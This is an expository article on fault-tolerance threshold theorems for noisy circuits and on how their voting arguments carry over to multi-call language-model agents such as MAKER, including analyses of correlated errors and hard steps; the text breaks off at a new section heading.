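# Language-model agent errors and the assumptions of fault-tolerance threshold theorems

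## What threshold theorems prove and what they assume

Threshold theorems prove that a computer built from unreliable parts can compute reliably for any length of time, given enough spare parts wired together in the right way. They assume that the parts give wrong outputs at random, nearly independently of one another, and less often than some fixed rate, called the threshold. If the parts err more often than that, redundancy doesn't help in the long run. John von Neumann proved the first such theorem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), and later ones cover memories, cellular automata and quantum computers. Since 2025, researchers have applied this reasoning to language-model agents, programs that work through a task by calling a language model many times.

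Here, a fault is a cause of errors, such as a voltage spike. An error is a wrong state or output. A failure is a final result that does not do what the task required. Threshold theorems allow any number of faults and errors during the process and put an upper bound on the probability of failure.

### A gate that sometimes misfires

A logic gate takes in a few bits and outputs one bit according to a fixed rule. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, and NAND gates alone are enough to compute any function of bits. In von Neumann's model, which is the standard form of gate noise, every gate misfires with the same small probability e, outputting the opposite of the correct bit. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) spells out the assumption that flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 are equally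 likely. Each misfire is independent of all the others and of everything else in the circuit. Von Neumann called this the simplest assumption and described a more realistic one, in which misfires may depend on each other and on the state of the network, as long as the probability of a misfire never exceeds e in any state. He did not work out the consequences of the more realistic assumption.

Without correction, even rare gate errors ruin a long computation. Von Neumann's example was a memory that holds one bit by sending it round a loop through a gate. Each pass flips the bit with probability e, so the gap between its probability of being correct and 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With e = 0.01, the bit is correct with probability 0.91 after ten passes and 0.57 after a hundred. Eventually the stored bit is almost independent of the original. Von Neumann called this irrelevance, and thought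 it a better description of the danger than falsehood.

### What a majority gate can repair

The remedy is to compute the same thing three times and vote. A three-input majority gate puts out whichever bit appears at least twice among its inputs. Suppose that all three inputs ought to carry the same bit, that each is wrong with probability p, and that they go wrong independently. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gate taking the vote is noisy too. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate misfires:

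(1 − e)(3p² − 2p³) + e(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

For small p, then, the vote roughly squares the error of its inputs, triples the result, and adds the gate's own noise.

Three such outputs, each from its own separate set of gates, can feed another majority gate, and more layers can be added in the same way. With e = 0.01 and perfect inputs, the error is 1% after the first layer, 1.029% after the second and 1.031% after the third. If each input is instead wrong with probability 20%, the error falls to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6%, 1.07% and 1.03% over the first five layers. In both cases, the error then stays at about 1.03%, even after a million layers.

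The error settles at the smaller solution of a quadratic equation, p = ½(1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))). This is 5.9% for e = 0.05, 14.6% for e = 0.10 and 31% for e = 0.15, and it reaches 50% at e = 1/6. When e is above 1/6, the equation has no real solution, and repeated layers of voting push the error towards 50%.

The figure of 1/6 is the gate error rate e at which noise cancels the gain from voting. When the inputs are only slightly better than coin tosses, a perfect majority vote of three multiplies their small lead over chance by 3/2. The gate's own noise multiplies that lead by 1 − 2e, which is 2/3 when e = 1/6.

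So far the circuit only remembers a bit. To compute, it has to combine different bits, and voting gives no protection there because the three inputs of a gate are no longer copies of each other. A single wrong input may spoil the output. If each input is wrong with probability p and the gate misfires with probability e, the best general bound on the output error is e + 3p. Von Neumann's construction therefore follows each computing layer with a layer that corrects the errors before the next computation. With one correction per computing layer, this works only if e is below 0.73%. At that limit the circuit's error rate settles at 6%, and keeping it to 2% requires gates that misfire at most 0.41% of the time. Von Neumann did not consider 0.73% an absolute limit, because further rounds of correction raise it. They cannot raise it past 1/6, because beyond that the majority gate cannot improve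 its inputs even under the most favourable conditions.

This first version needs too many gates to be practical. Each further layer triples the number of gates, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

### Why the last gate sets a floor

The circuit's answer comes from one final gate, which fails with probability e. If e = 0.01, the answer is wrong in at least 1% of runs, even if the computation is shorter or has more redundancy before that gate.

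von Neumann's way round this was to stop relying on single wires. In the scheme he called multiplexing, each bit travels on a bundle of N wires. If at least 93% of them carry a 1 the bundle counts as a 1, if at most 7% do it counts as a 0, and anything in between is a malfunction. Every operation on bundles is followed by a stage that pushes a bundle at 90% back up towards 100%. For NAND gates the scheme tolerates misfire rates up to about 1.07%, and below that the probability of a malfunction drops very fast as the bundles get thicker. At e = 0.005 he put it at 2.7% for 1,000 wires and at 1.6 in ten billion for 10,000. A machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between malfunctions, and a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

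In his blog post *Majority Gate Reality* (2008), Dave Bacon argues that the error floor returns if a gate takes the final vote on the bundle, and asks why we should assume that a person would take it without error. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, gives the usual defence of assuming a perfect reader, which is that decoding only serves to tell an outside observer what the result means. Inside the machine, the result can stay in its redundant form and go straight into the next computation, so the floor applies only once, when the result is read out, however long the computation runs.

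### The theorem and the exact thresholds

Evans and Schulman (2003) state the general result in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. If the gate noise e is below the threshold for gates with k inputs, there is a constant δ, smaller than 1/2, such that every function from bits to one bit has a noisy circuit that computes it with error probability at most δ on every input. The same δ works for every function, however complicated. "Reliable" in this literature means only that the output is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin.

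The theorem does not guarantee an error-free run. If a circuit has a billion gates and e is 0.005, about five million gates misfire each time it runs. The redundancy keeps these errors from accumulating.

Von Neumann's method also needs far fewer gates than tripling at every layer. According to Gács, it turns a circuit of n perfect gates into one with on the order of n log n noisy gates. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions. Some functions do need the logarithmic factor, including parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. An earlier proof of this appears to have been wrong, and *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1990) gives a new one.

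*Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1988) gave the first proof that some noise level below 1/2 is too much for every design, not just for majority voting. The proof uses information theory. A gate that flips its output with probability e behaves exactly like one that, with probability 2e, replaces its output with a fair coin toss. At most a fraction 1 − 2e of the information about an input bit therefore gets through the gate. A gate with k inputs can combine the information they carry, so each layer multiplies the information by at most k(1 − 2e). If that number is below 1, information about a distant input dies out on the way to the output. This gives an upper limit on e of 1/2 − 1/(2k), or 1/3 for gates with three inputs. A noisy telephone line can carry messages at any flip rate below 1/2, because communication theory assumes that the sender and receiver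 encode and decode without mistakes, whereas in a noisy computer the parts that correct errors also make them.

Pippenger's proof covers formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds exactly one other gate, and later work found exact thresholds for them. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that von Neumann's 1/6 is the true limit for three-input gates of any kind, however they are connected. Evans and Schulman extended this to every odd k, with a threshold of 1/2 − 2^(k−2)/(k·C), where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. This is again the rate at which a gate's noise cancels what a majority vote gains. Gates with an even number of inputs are harder to analyze because a majority vote can tie. Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*,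 found the limit for two-input NAND gates to be (3 − √7)/4, and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that no other two-input gates tolerate more noise.

| Gates in the formula | Largest tolerable misfire rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 8.856% | Evans and Pippenger; Unger |
| Three inputs | 16.7% | Hajek and Weller |
| Five inputs | 23.3% | Evans and Schulman |
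| Seven inputs | 27.1% | Evans and Schulman |

These figures apply when every gate misfires at exactly the same rate and the designer knows that rate, or in the phrase of Hajek and Weller, when the gates are "reliably unreliable", so they are not quite specifications for judging a component. The constructions that reach the limit rely on some errors cancelling others, and a gate that works better than expected can disrupt this cancellation. For three-input gates that misfire at rate e or less, Hajek and Weller could place the threshold only somewhere between 8.4% and 16.7%. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that for two-input gates there is a rate below 8.856% at which uniformly bad gates can compute anything, while a mixture of gates at that rate and perfect gates, chosen by an opponent, can compute almost nothing. When components' error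 rates vary and are only roughly known, as is usual outside mathematics, some positive threshold still exists, but its value depends on the design.

### The premises

Six assumptions carry the proofs.

1. Misfires are nearly independent. The term 3p² comes from multiplying the chance that one copy is wrong by the chance that another is. If the copies always went wrong together, the majority would be wrong with probability p and the vote would be useless.

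2. The misfire rate stays below the threshold, for every gate and at every moment, and does not grow with the size of the machine. von Neumann himself thought a constant rate unrealistic. A real component's rate may change with its inputs, its past and its surroundings, and is likely to differ from one specimen to the next.

3. Every gate has a known correct output. A gate's rule fixes what it should put out for any inputs, and the inputs to a vote are meant to be copies of one bit, so "wrong" has a definite meaning at every point in the circuit.

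4. The possible outputs are few. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, who analysed an engineering version of the scheme with three copies of each module, note that two possible values and an odd number of voters guarantee a clear majority. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) takes up gates with more than two output values, a case that von Neumann had left open, but an alphabet is still a list of symbols drawn up beforehand.

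5. The correcting parts fail no more systematically than the rest. The recursion for the majority gate already includes the voter's own noise, at the same rate e and independent of the errors it is there to correct. The wiring gets more generous treatment: as Gács points out, von Neumann had to assume that his intricate pattern of connections was immune to errors.

6. Nobody aims the faults. Random misfires hit two copies of the same bit only by coincidence, but an opponent who knew the design could pick out exactly those two. Faults with no restriction on their behaviour, which computer scientists call Byzantine, need a theory of their own.

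Lyons and Vanderkulk quantified the premise about correcting parts. They took a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission without a breakdown and divided it into modules, each built in triplicate with its own voting circuits. With perfect voters, finer division can bring the computer's reliability as close to 100% as one likes. If each module's voting circuitry works with probability 0.999, reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules. Dividing further lowers it because voter failures become the main cause of breakdowns. They also found that triplication does not help a module that works less than half the time.

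### How much independence the proofs need

The proofs do not require errors to be strictly independent, a condition that would be hard for any physical system to meet, let alone an agent. Gács, who worked with cellular automata (rows of identical simple machines that update themselves from their neighbours' states), allowed what he called "a little more" than independent errors. His condition is that, for any r places and moments in the computation, the probability of errors at all r of them is at most e^r. If e = 0.01, the probability is at most one in 10,000 for any given pair and one in a million for any given three. The condition does not restrict what the other parts do meanwhile.

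A vote among three copies shows why this can be enough. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. There are three pairs of copies, and the probability that both copies in a given pair are wrong is at most e², so the majority is wrong with probability at most 3e². For small e, this is very close to the probability for independent copies. Similarly, the output of a large circuit is wrong only if many misfires fall into particular patterns, and a proof can add up the probabilities of those patterns without assuming that the misfires are independent.

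The condition allows noise that depends on history. Suppose a gate's misfire rate can vary with everything that has happened so far, including earlier misfires, but never exceeds e. Then for any r gates taken in order, the first misfires with probability at most e, the second misfires with probability at most e given that the first did, and so on, so the probability that all r misfire is at most e^r. This is essentially the more realistic assumption that von Neumann described and set aside. Unger confirms that circuits can still compute at some constant noise rate when noise depends on a gate's inputs and on previous gates, though that rate is almost certainly much lower than 8.856%. One reason is that such noise could be absent whenever a gate's inputs are already wrong, so a misfire would never correct a bad value by luck.

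The theorem can still apply when correlation goes beyond this. If every group of r gates has a probability of at most q^r of misfiring together, where q is somewhat larger than the average rate, the theorem holds with q in place of e. For example, a pair that misfires together four times in 10,000, instead of the one time expected under independence, fits q = 0.02. A design that tolerates 2% noise can handle this correlation, provided larger groups satisfy the same bound.

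An error cause shared by all the copies breaks the joint bound. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors come from a single cause that affects every copy at once. Then all r copies, and therefore their majority vote, are wrong with probability at least 0.005, however large r is. For the bound q^r to hold, q would have to be at least 0.59 for ten copies and 0.95 for a hundred, far above any threshold. The bound also fails if a component's error rate is too high, if the voter goes wrong whenever the copies do, or if an adversary can make two copies fail together. A difference between gates and agents therefore undermines the argument only if it breaks the bound for every tolerable q, or if it makes the bound meaningless because no output counts as correct.

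The bound applies to fresh misfires, meaning outputs that are wrong given the inputs the gate received. Errors passed on from earlier gates can be heavily correlated, even in von Neumann's own circuits, because one wrong wire that splits into three gives three wrong wires. To address this, he shuffled the wires of a bundle between stages so that the three inputs of each majority gate came from unrelated places. He warned that without such shuffling, a machine with feedback, where a signal can return to the gate it came from, might retain its errors and keep repeating them.

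## How the theorems' reasoning was carried over to language-model agents

An agent that never repairs its mistakes must get every step right. A step is one unit of work whose output feeds the next, such as a model call or a tool action. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^n. For p = 0.99, that is 90.4% at ten steps, 36.6% at a hundred and 0.004% at a thousand. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to argue against relying on better models alone. Even at 99.9% per step, a hundred-step workflow fails almost one time in ten.

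Von Neumann's looped memory decays in much the same way, and the proposed remedy is also his, which is to make several attempts at each step and vote before going on. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this method and completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. The paper appeals to error correction in communication, memory and quantum computing generally, and does not cite von Neumann. But its argument resembles a threshold theorem, with redundancy that grows slowly as the task gets longer.

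### One move per call

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. Cognizant (2025), whose lab built MAKER, reports that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks when they had to produce the whole solution themselves.

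MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, and the next prompt includes these but no earlier moves or positions. Meyerson and colleagues expect an agent that works through the whole task in one call to become less reliable as its own output accumulates. With single-move calls, they found that the per-step error rate (the probability that a step's output is wrong given its input) stayed about the same as they added disks.

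MAKER also treats excessive length and incorrect formatting as signs of confusion. It discards any reply longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and any reply in the wrong format, including those that give a position in which a disk is missing or appears twice. In one reply at step 539,011, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies.

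### First to lead by k votes

MAKER attempts each step several times and counts identical answers. It stops repeating a step when one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule known as first-to-ahead-by-k voting.

To calculate how often the right answer wins, Meyerson and colleagues take the least favourable case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Let each vote be right with probability p, independently of the others. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes of its own, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The rival wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is, so these are the odds in favour of the right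 answer. Its probability of winning is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, the probability that every step is right is this expression raised to the power s. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong steps is close to s × ((1 − p)/p)^k, so each extra vote of lead divides it by p/(1 − p). To complete the task with probability t, k must be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

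which grows only with the logarithm of s. The total number of calls grows as s log s, the same rate as the n log n gates of von Neumann's construction.

Under this formula, voting helps only when p is above 1/2. Below that, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The threshold is therefore an error rate of 50%, compared with 16.7% for three-input majority gates. It is higher because an ordinary computer program counts MAKER's votes and the analysis treats that program as perfect, whereas von Neumann's majority gates are noisy. A perfect voter also removes the lower limit on the error rate, so raising k can make errors as rare as desired. MAKER can therefore aim for a run in which every committed step is correct.

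### Twenty disks

The strategy determines the correct move in every position, so Meyerson and colleagues could test models on a sample of steps and score the answers directly. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they tried. It was wrong on 0.22% of steps. Without voting, it would typically make its first error after about 450 moves, and its chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error would be about 1 in 10^1003.

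With p = 0.9978, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 0.0022. With a lead of two votes, the expected number of wrong steps in the whole task is 5.1 and the chance of success is 0.6%. With a lead of three, these become 0.011 and 98.9%, so k = 3 is the smallest lead that meets the 95% target. It requires slightly more than three votes per step on average, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the run would cost $3,500. By the same formula, k = 4 would be enough for two billion steps, and k = 8 for the 64-disk puzzle of the legend, which takes about 1.8 × 10^19 moves.

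Models with higher error rates need a larger lead, k. Gpt-4.1-nano, which was wrong on 36% of steps, would need k = 29 and about a hundred votes per step. Llama-3.2-3B got every tested step wrong, so no value of k would help.

### What the votes showed about independence

In the full run, MAKER made every move correctly. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicts. The run would also have succeeded under the simpler rule that the first answer to reach three votes wins. But one success cannot show whether the chance of success was 98.9% or 60%. The individual votes are better evidence of whether the errors were independent.

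Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found none that it got wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently uncorrelated, but the test was too small to show much. Independent errors at a rate of 0.22% would probably produce no double errors, since the expected number in 10,000 steps is only 0.05. But dangerously correlated errors could have produced the same result. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of error on 2.2% of the steps, giving the same wrong answer each time it erred on a given step, and was never wrong on the rest. Its average error rate would still be 0.22%, and the test would have an 11% chance of finding no double errors. Yet in the full task, voting with k = 3 would let through about 32 wrong steps.

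The first two votes on each step of the full run provide a test a hundred times as large, and here errors did coincide more often than independent errors would. If errors had been independent and occurred at a uniform rate, both votes would have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they counted the long replies, especially if they also repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Discarding these replies hardly changed the average error rate and mainly helped by removing some of the double errors.

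After two identical wrong votes on a step, the right answer wins 99.8% of the time if the chance of error on each later vote remains 0.22%. Double errors matter because they are a sign that later votes on the same step are also likely to be wrong.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step. At least eight of the first 17 votes must have been wrong, because the step was still undecided after them. If errors were independent with a uniform rate of 0.22%, the chance of this happening anywhere in the run would be less than one in 70 billion.

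The sample replies suggest that the model misread the order of the disks. The prompt listed the disks on the third peg from bottom to top, as 14, 11, 10, 9 and so on down to 2. Disk 2 was therefore free to move, and the right move was to put it on disk 13, which was alone on the middle peg. In the replies behind both wrong answers, the model took disk 14, the first on the list, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Every replica had the same prompt and so was exposed to the same misreading. This makes it a common-mode error, one that can affect many replicas at once because they share a cause.

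The two wrong answers contained the same move and differed only in the resulting position, where one put disk 13 at the front of the list and the other at the end. MAKER compares whole answers, so it counted them as separate candidates, which split the votes for the mistaken move.

After the decision, Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples and found that the right answer's lead kept growing. Step 10,241 was therefore not a hard step, meaning one on which the model's most likely output is wrong, but it may have been close to being one. If the right answer gets 55% of votes and a single rival gets 45%, choosing the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right one only 65% of the time. The predicted success rate of 98.9% does not account for steps like that.

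### What MAKER took as given

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, because they wanted to test how well models carry out a plan separately from how well models make one. In their view, the central open question about how widely the method applies is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had agents split the problem and vote on the split as well as the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

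They also assumed that errors were independent and identically distributed across steps, which they considered reasonable because the steps of the puzzle are so alike. They acknowledged that a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and that one such step can ruin a long task. They suggested several remedies, including rewording the prompt between votes. This might have helped at step 10,241 if the new wording had made clear which end of the list was the top.

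### Two other versions of the argument

Patel and colleagues, at the company Lyzr, state their assumptions formally. Their Six Sigma Agent divides a business task into small actions and samples each one five times, using models from different companies. It groups answers with similar meanings and chooses from the largest group. If the vote is too close, it draws more samples, up to 13. The analysis assumes that:

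- samples drawn with different random seeds err independently;
- each sample is wrong less than half the time;
- samples that err seldom agree on the same wrong answer.

Under these assumptions, the error rate after voting is at most the probability that a majority of samples are wrong. With five samples that are each wrong 5% of the time, this is 0.116%. The paper's main result is 3.4 errors per million actions with 13 samples, but according to its appendix, the error figures come from this formula, so they do not test the assumptions behind it. At the same 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 samples, not 3.4.

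Two samples drawn with different random seeds are independent for a given action, but across actions of varying difficulty their errors are still correlated, because both tend to fail on the difficult ones. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.42, which fell to 0.18 when they varied the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) and to 0.08 when they used different model families. To account for a correlation ρ, they assume that with probability ρ all the samples are right or wrong together. This adds ρ × p to the error rate, where p is the error rate of a single sample, regardless of the number of samples. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the result is about 4,000 errors per million.

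They nevertheless conclude that 11 samples can meet the target of 3.4 per million with a correlation as high as 0.99. By their own formulas, however, 11 samples miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 meet it only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. They do accept that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a theorem that does not need the error rate to be below one half. It concerns plurality voting, which chooses the most common output even if that output has less than half the votes. Suppose that at every step reached without error, the correct output is more likely than each wrong output by at least a margin γ, and that there are at most A possible wrong outputs. Take m independent votes per step. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities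 strays from its expected value, a given wrong output gets at least as many votes as the correct one with probability at most e^(−mγ²/2). Adding this up over A wrong outputs and n steps shows that the whole task fails with probability at most δ if

m ≥ (2/γ²) × ln(An/δ)

A model could satisfy this condition while being wrong most of the time. If the correct output has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, the margin is 0.3, and 260 votes per step are enough for a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed, and the theorem gives no guarantee when there is no margin.

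Zhao and colleagues also prove that the logarithm is unavoidable for some tasks if the agent gets no feedback on whether its steps are correct. Their example is a walk down a branching tree in which each call favours the correct branch by a margin of γ, and the agent can't tell from anything further down that it took a wrong branch.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes independent votes, which an average error rate does not guarantee. Their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also gave results like those at MAKER's unusual steps. They had the model work through chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous result, with numbers of up to 16 digits. It was wrong on 4.9% of steps, but the rate varied so sharply from step to step that a single error rate did not describe the data. With plurality voting among 15 votes, all 96 steps in six chains were still correct. Single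 samples would have made four or five errors, so voting probably helped, but 96 steps are too few to tell whether it reduced the error rate to 1% or to one in a million.

### The assumptions beside the theorems' premises

Each premise of the threshold theorems has a counterpart in the three analyses, though sometimes only an implicit one.

| Premise of the threshold theorems | Meyerson and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
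|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are nearly independent | Votes are independent | Samples with different seeds err independently | Votes on a given step are independent |
| The error rate is below a threshold everywhere | Same rate at every step, below 1/2 | Below 1/2 for every action | Correct output leads every wrong one by γ at every step |
| Each part has a known correct output | The strategy fixes the move and the new position | Each action has one correct output | Each step has one correct output |
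| Possible outputs are few | Short answers, compared exactly | Any number, if wrong answers seldom agree | At most A wrong outputs |
| Correcting parts are sound | A program counts votes and checks format | Software groups the answers, then a model picks one from the largest group | Votes are counted exactly |
| Nobody aims the faults | No adversary | Errors are not adversarial | Fixed probabilities at each step |

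The premise about the number of outputs works differently for agents. Having many possible outputs can help, because wrong votes may be split among different answers, as they were to some extent at step 10,241. This can't happen when an action has a yes-or-no answer, since there is only one wrong answer.

The correcting parts are weakest in the Six Sigma Agent, where a language model makes the final choice within the winning group. The error-rate formula leaves out mistakes in that choice.

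*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) connects MAKER to coding theory, the study of how to send data reliably over noisy channels. The paper treats MAKER as an instance of a general result in which cross-checking reduces errors, layer by layer, to a floor near zero. MAKER resembles that result in structure but not in mechanism, because the model behind the result covers only erasures, which are answers known to be missing, while MAKER has to handle answers that are present but wrong.

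The first two rows of the table are linked. Fresh samples from the same prompt are independent, so when MAKER's errors coincided too often, the likely reason was that some steps had much higher error rates than others. Gács's condition allows error rates to vary below a fixed limit, but the required lead in votes, k, must then be large enough for the worst step. If any of the million steps might have an error rate of 45%, with all the wrong votes going to the same answer, the formula requires a lead of 84 votes instead of three. The run would still succeed 95% of the time, but the easy steps would need 28 times as many votes. At an error rate of 50%, no lead is large enough.

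## Steps on which the model's most likely answer is wrong

Voting corrects sampling noise, meaning mistakes that change from one attempt to the next. A model adding two long numbers may drop a carry on one attempt and miscopy a digit on another. These slips lead to different wrong sums, so the correct sum usually gets the most votes. A systematic misunderstanding keeps producing the same wrong answer. The misreading at MAKER's step 10,241 was systematic, although the correct reading was still more common there. When the wrong answer is more common than the correct one, the step is a hard step, and extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

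### What the votes converge on

As the number of samples from one prompt grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this fact, the law of large numbers, to prove that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the right answer's chance of winning falls toward zero. The vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as "blind to systematic bias."

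Suppose a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Under first-to-ahead-by-k voting, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5^k). This is 23% for k = 3 and 1.7% for k = 10, both worse than the 40% for a single sample.

One step like this can decide a long task. Suppose that a task has 1,000 steps, and that the model is right 99% of the time on all but one of them and 40% of the time on the last. The average error rate is 1.06%, hardly different from the 1% it would be without the hard step. The chance of completing the task depends on the lead as follows:

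| Lead required (k) | Hard step is right | Other 999 steps are all right | Whole task is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 40% | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 31% | 90% | 28% |
| 3 | 23% | 99.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.7% | almost 100% | 1.7% |

Requiring a lead of two votes works best here, but it still fails almost three times in four. Without the hard step, requiring a lead of three would succeed 99.9% of the time.

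Zhao and colleagues' theorem implies that the correct answer can be the model's most likely one even when the error rate is above one half, if the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that, in one set of logged answers, the correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of problems but was the most common answer on 45%. Plurality voting could therefore succeed on more than twice as many of these problems as a rule that requires a majority.

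How often the most common answer is wrong depends on how difficult the questions are for the model. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates* found that, in each of two settings, the model gave the correct answer at least once on 6.6% of all problems but gave a particular wrong answer more often. The proportion was much higher in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested small Qwen and Llama models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Majority voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, although Llama was close to random guessing to begin with. These exam questions are much harder than moving one disk, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many steps in an agent's task are hard. Measuring that requires sampling the steps of a long task one by one.

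### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) did this for the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The Checkers Jumping board is a row of cells with n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell next to it or jump over one checker of the other colour into the empty cell. The aim is to swap the two colours, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 checkers a side.

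Pushkin and Abbe tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, as well as Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied a winning strategy, and each call produced one move and the resulting board. For all four models and both puzzles, separate calls succeeded on much larger puzzles than a single long reply did.

In the Towers of Hanoi, the error rate stayed below 8% on every step for up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but very high on a few. With 12 or more checkers a side, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on some steps, and GPT-5.2 had similar peaks with 15 a side. MAKER's success in the Towers of Hanoi is therefore weak evidence about other tasks, even ones with far fewer steps.

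On the hard steps, the models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the wrong board. Pushkin and Abbe sampled one of o4-mini's hardest steps 50 times, with 13 checkers a side. Every reply had the correct move, but the replies split 33 to 17 between two versions of the resulting board. The model usually left out one red checker when another joined a long row of them, which made the board one cell too short. Language models are known to have difficulty copying long runs of the same symbol. In the Towers of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the checkers or the cells too, but leave testing this to later work.

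A much simpler safeguard could also help on these steps. MAKER discards positions in which a disk is missing, and a program could likewise discard boards with the wrong number of checkers. The remaining votes would then favour the correct board if most of the wrong ones have a checker too few or too many. This check catches only mistakes that break a rule a program can test, so a legal but incorrect move would pass.

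Hard steps also differ between models. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini had the most trouble at steps 150 and 168, near the end of the puzzle, and GPT-5.2 at steps 16 and 17, near the beginning. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake, adding a blue checker to a long row of blue ones.

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model solved the whole puzzle, first using MAKER's voting rule with a required lead of three votes, and then using LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbe propose.

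| Model | Checkers a side | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 0% | 60% |

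With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15, and nearly all with 16. A developer who tested it at 14 and extrapolated from the error rate would have badly overestimated its results at 15. Pushkin and Abbe conclude that more votes would not have helped, because the errors on the hard steps are "systematic rather than stochastic".

### Approaching the step from further back

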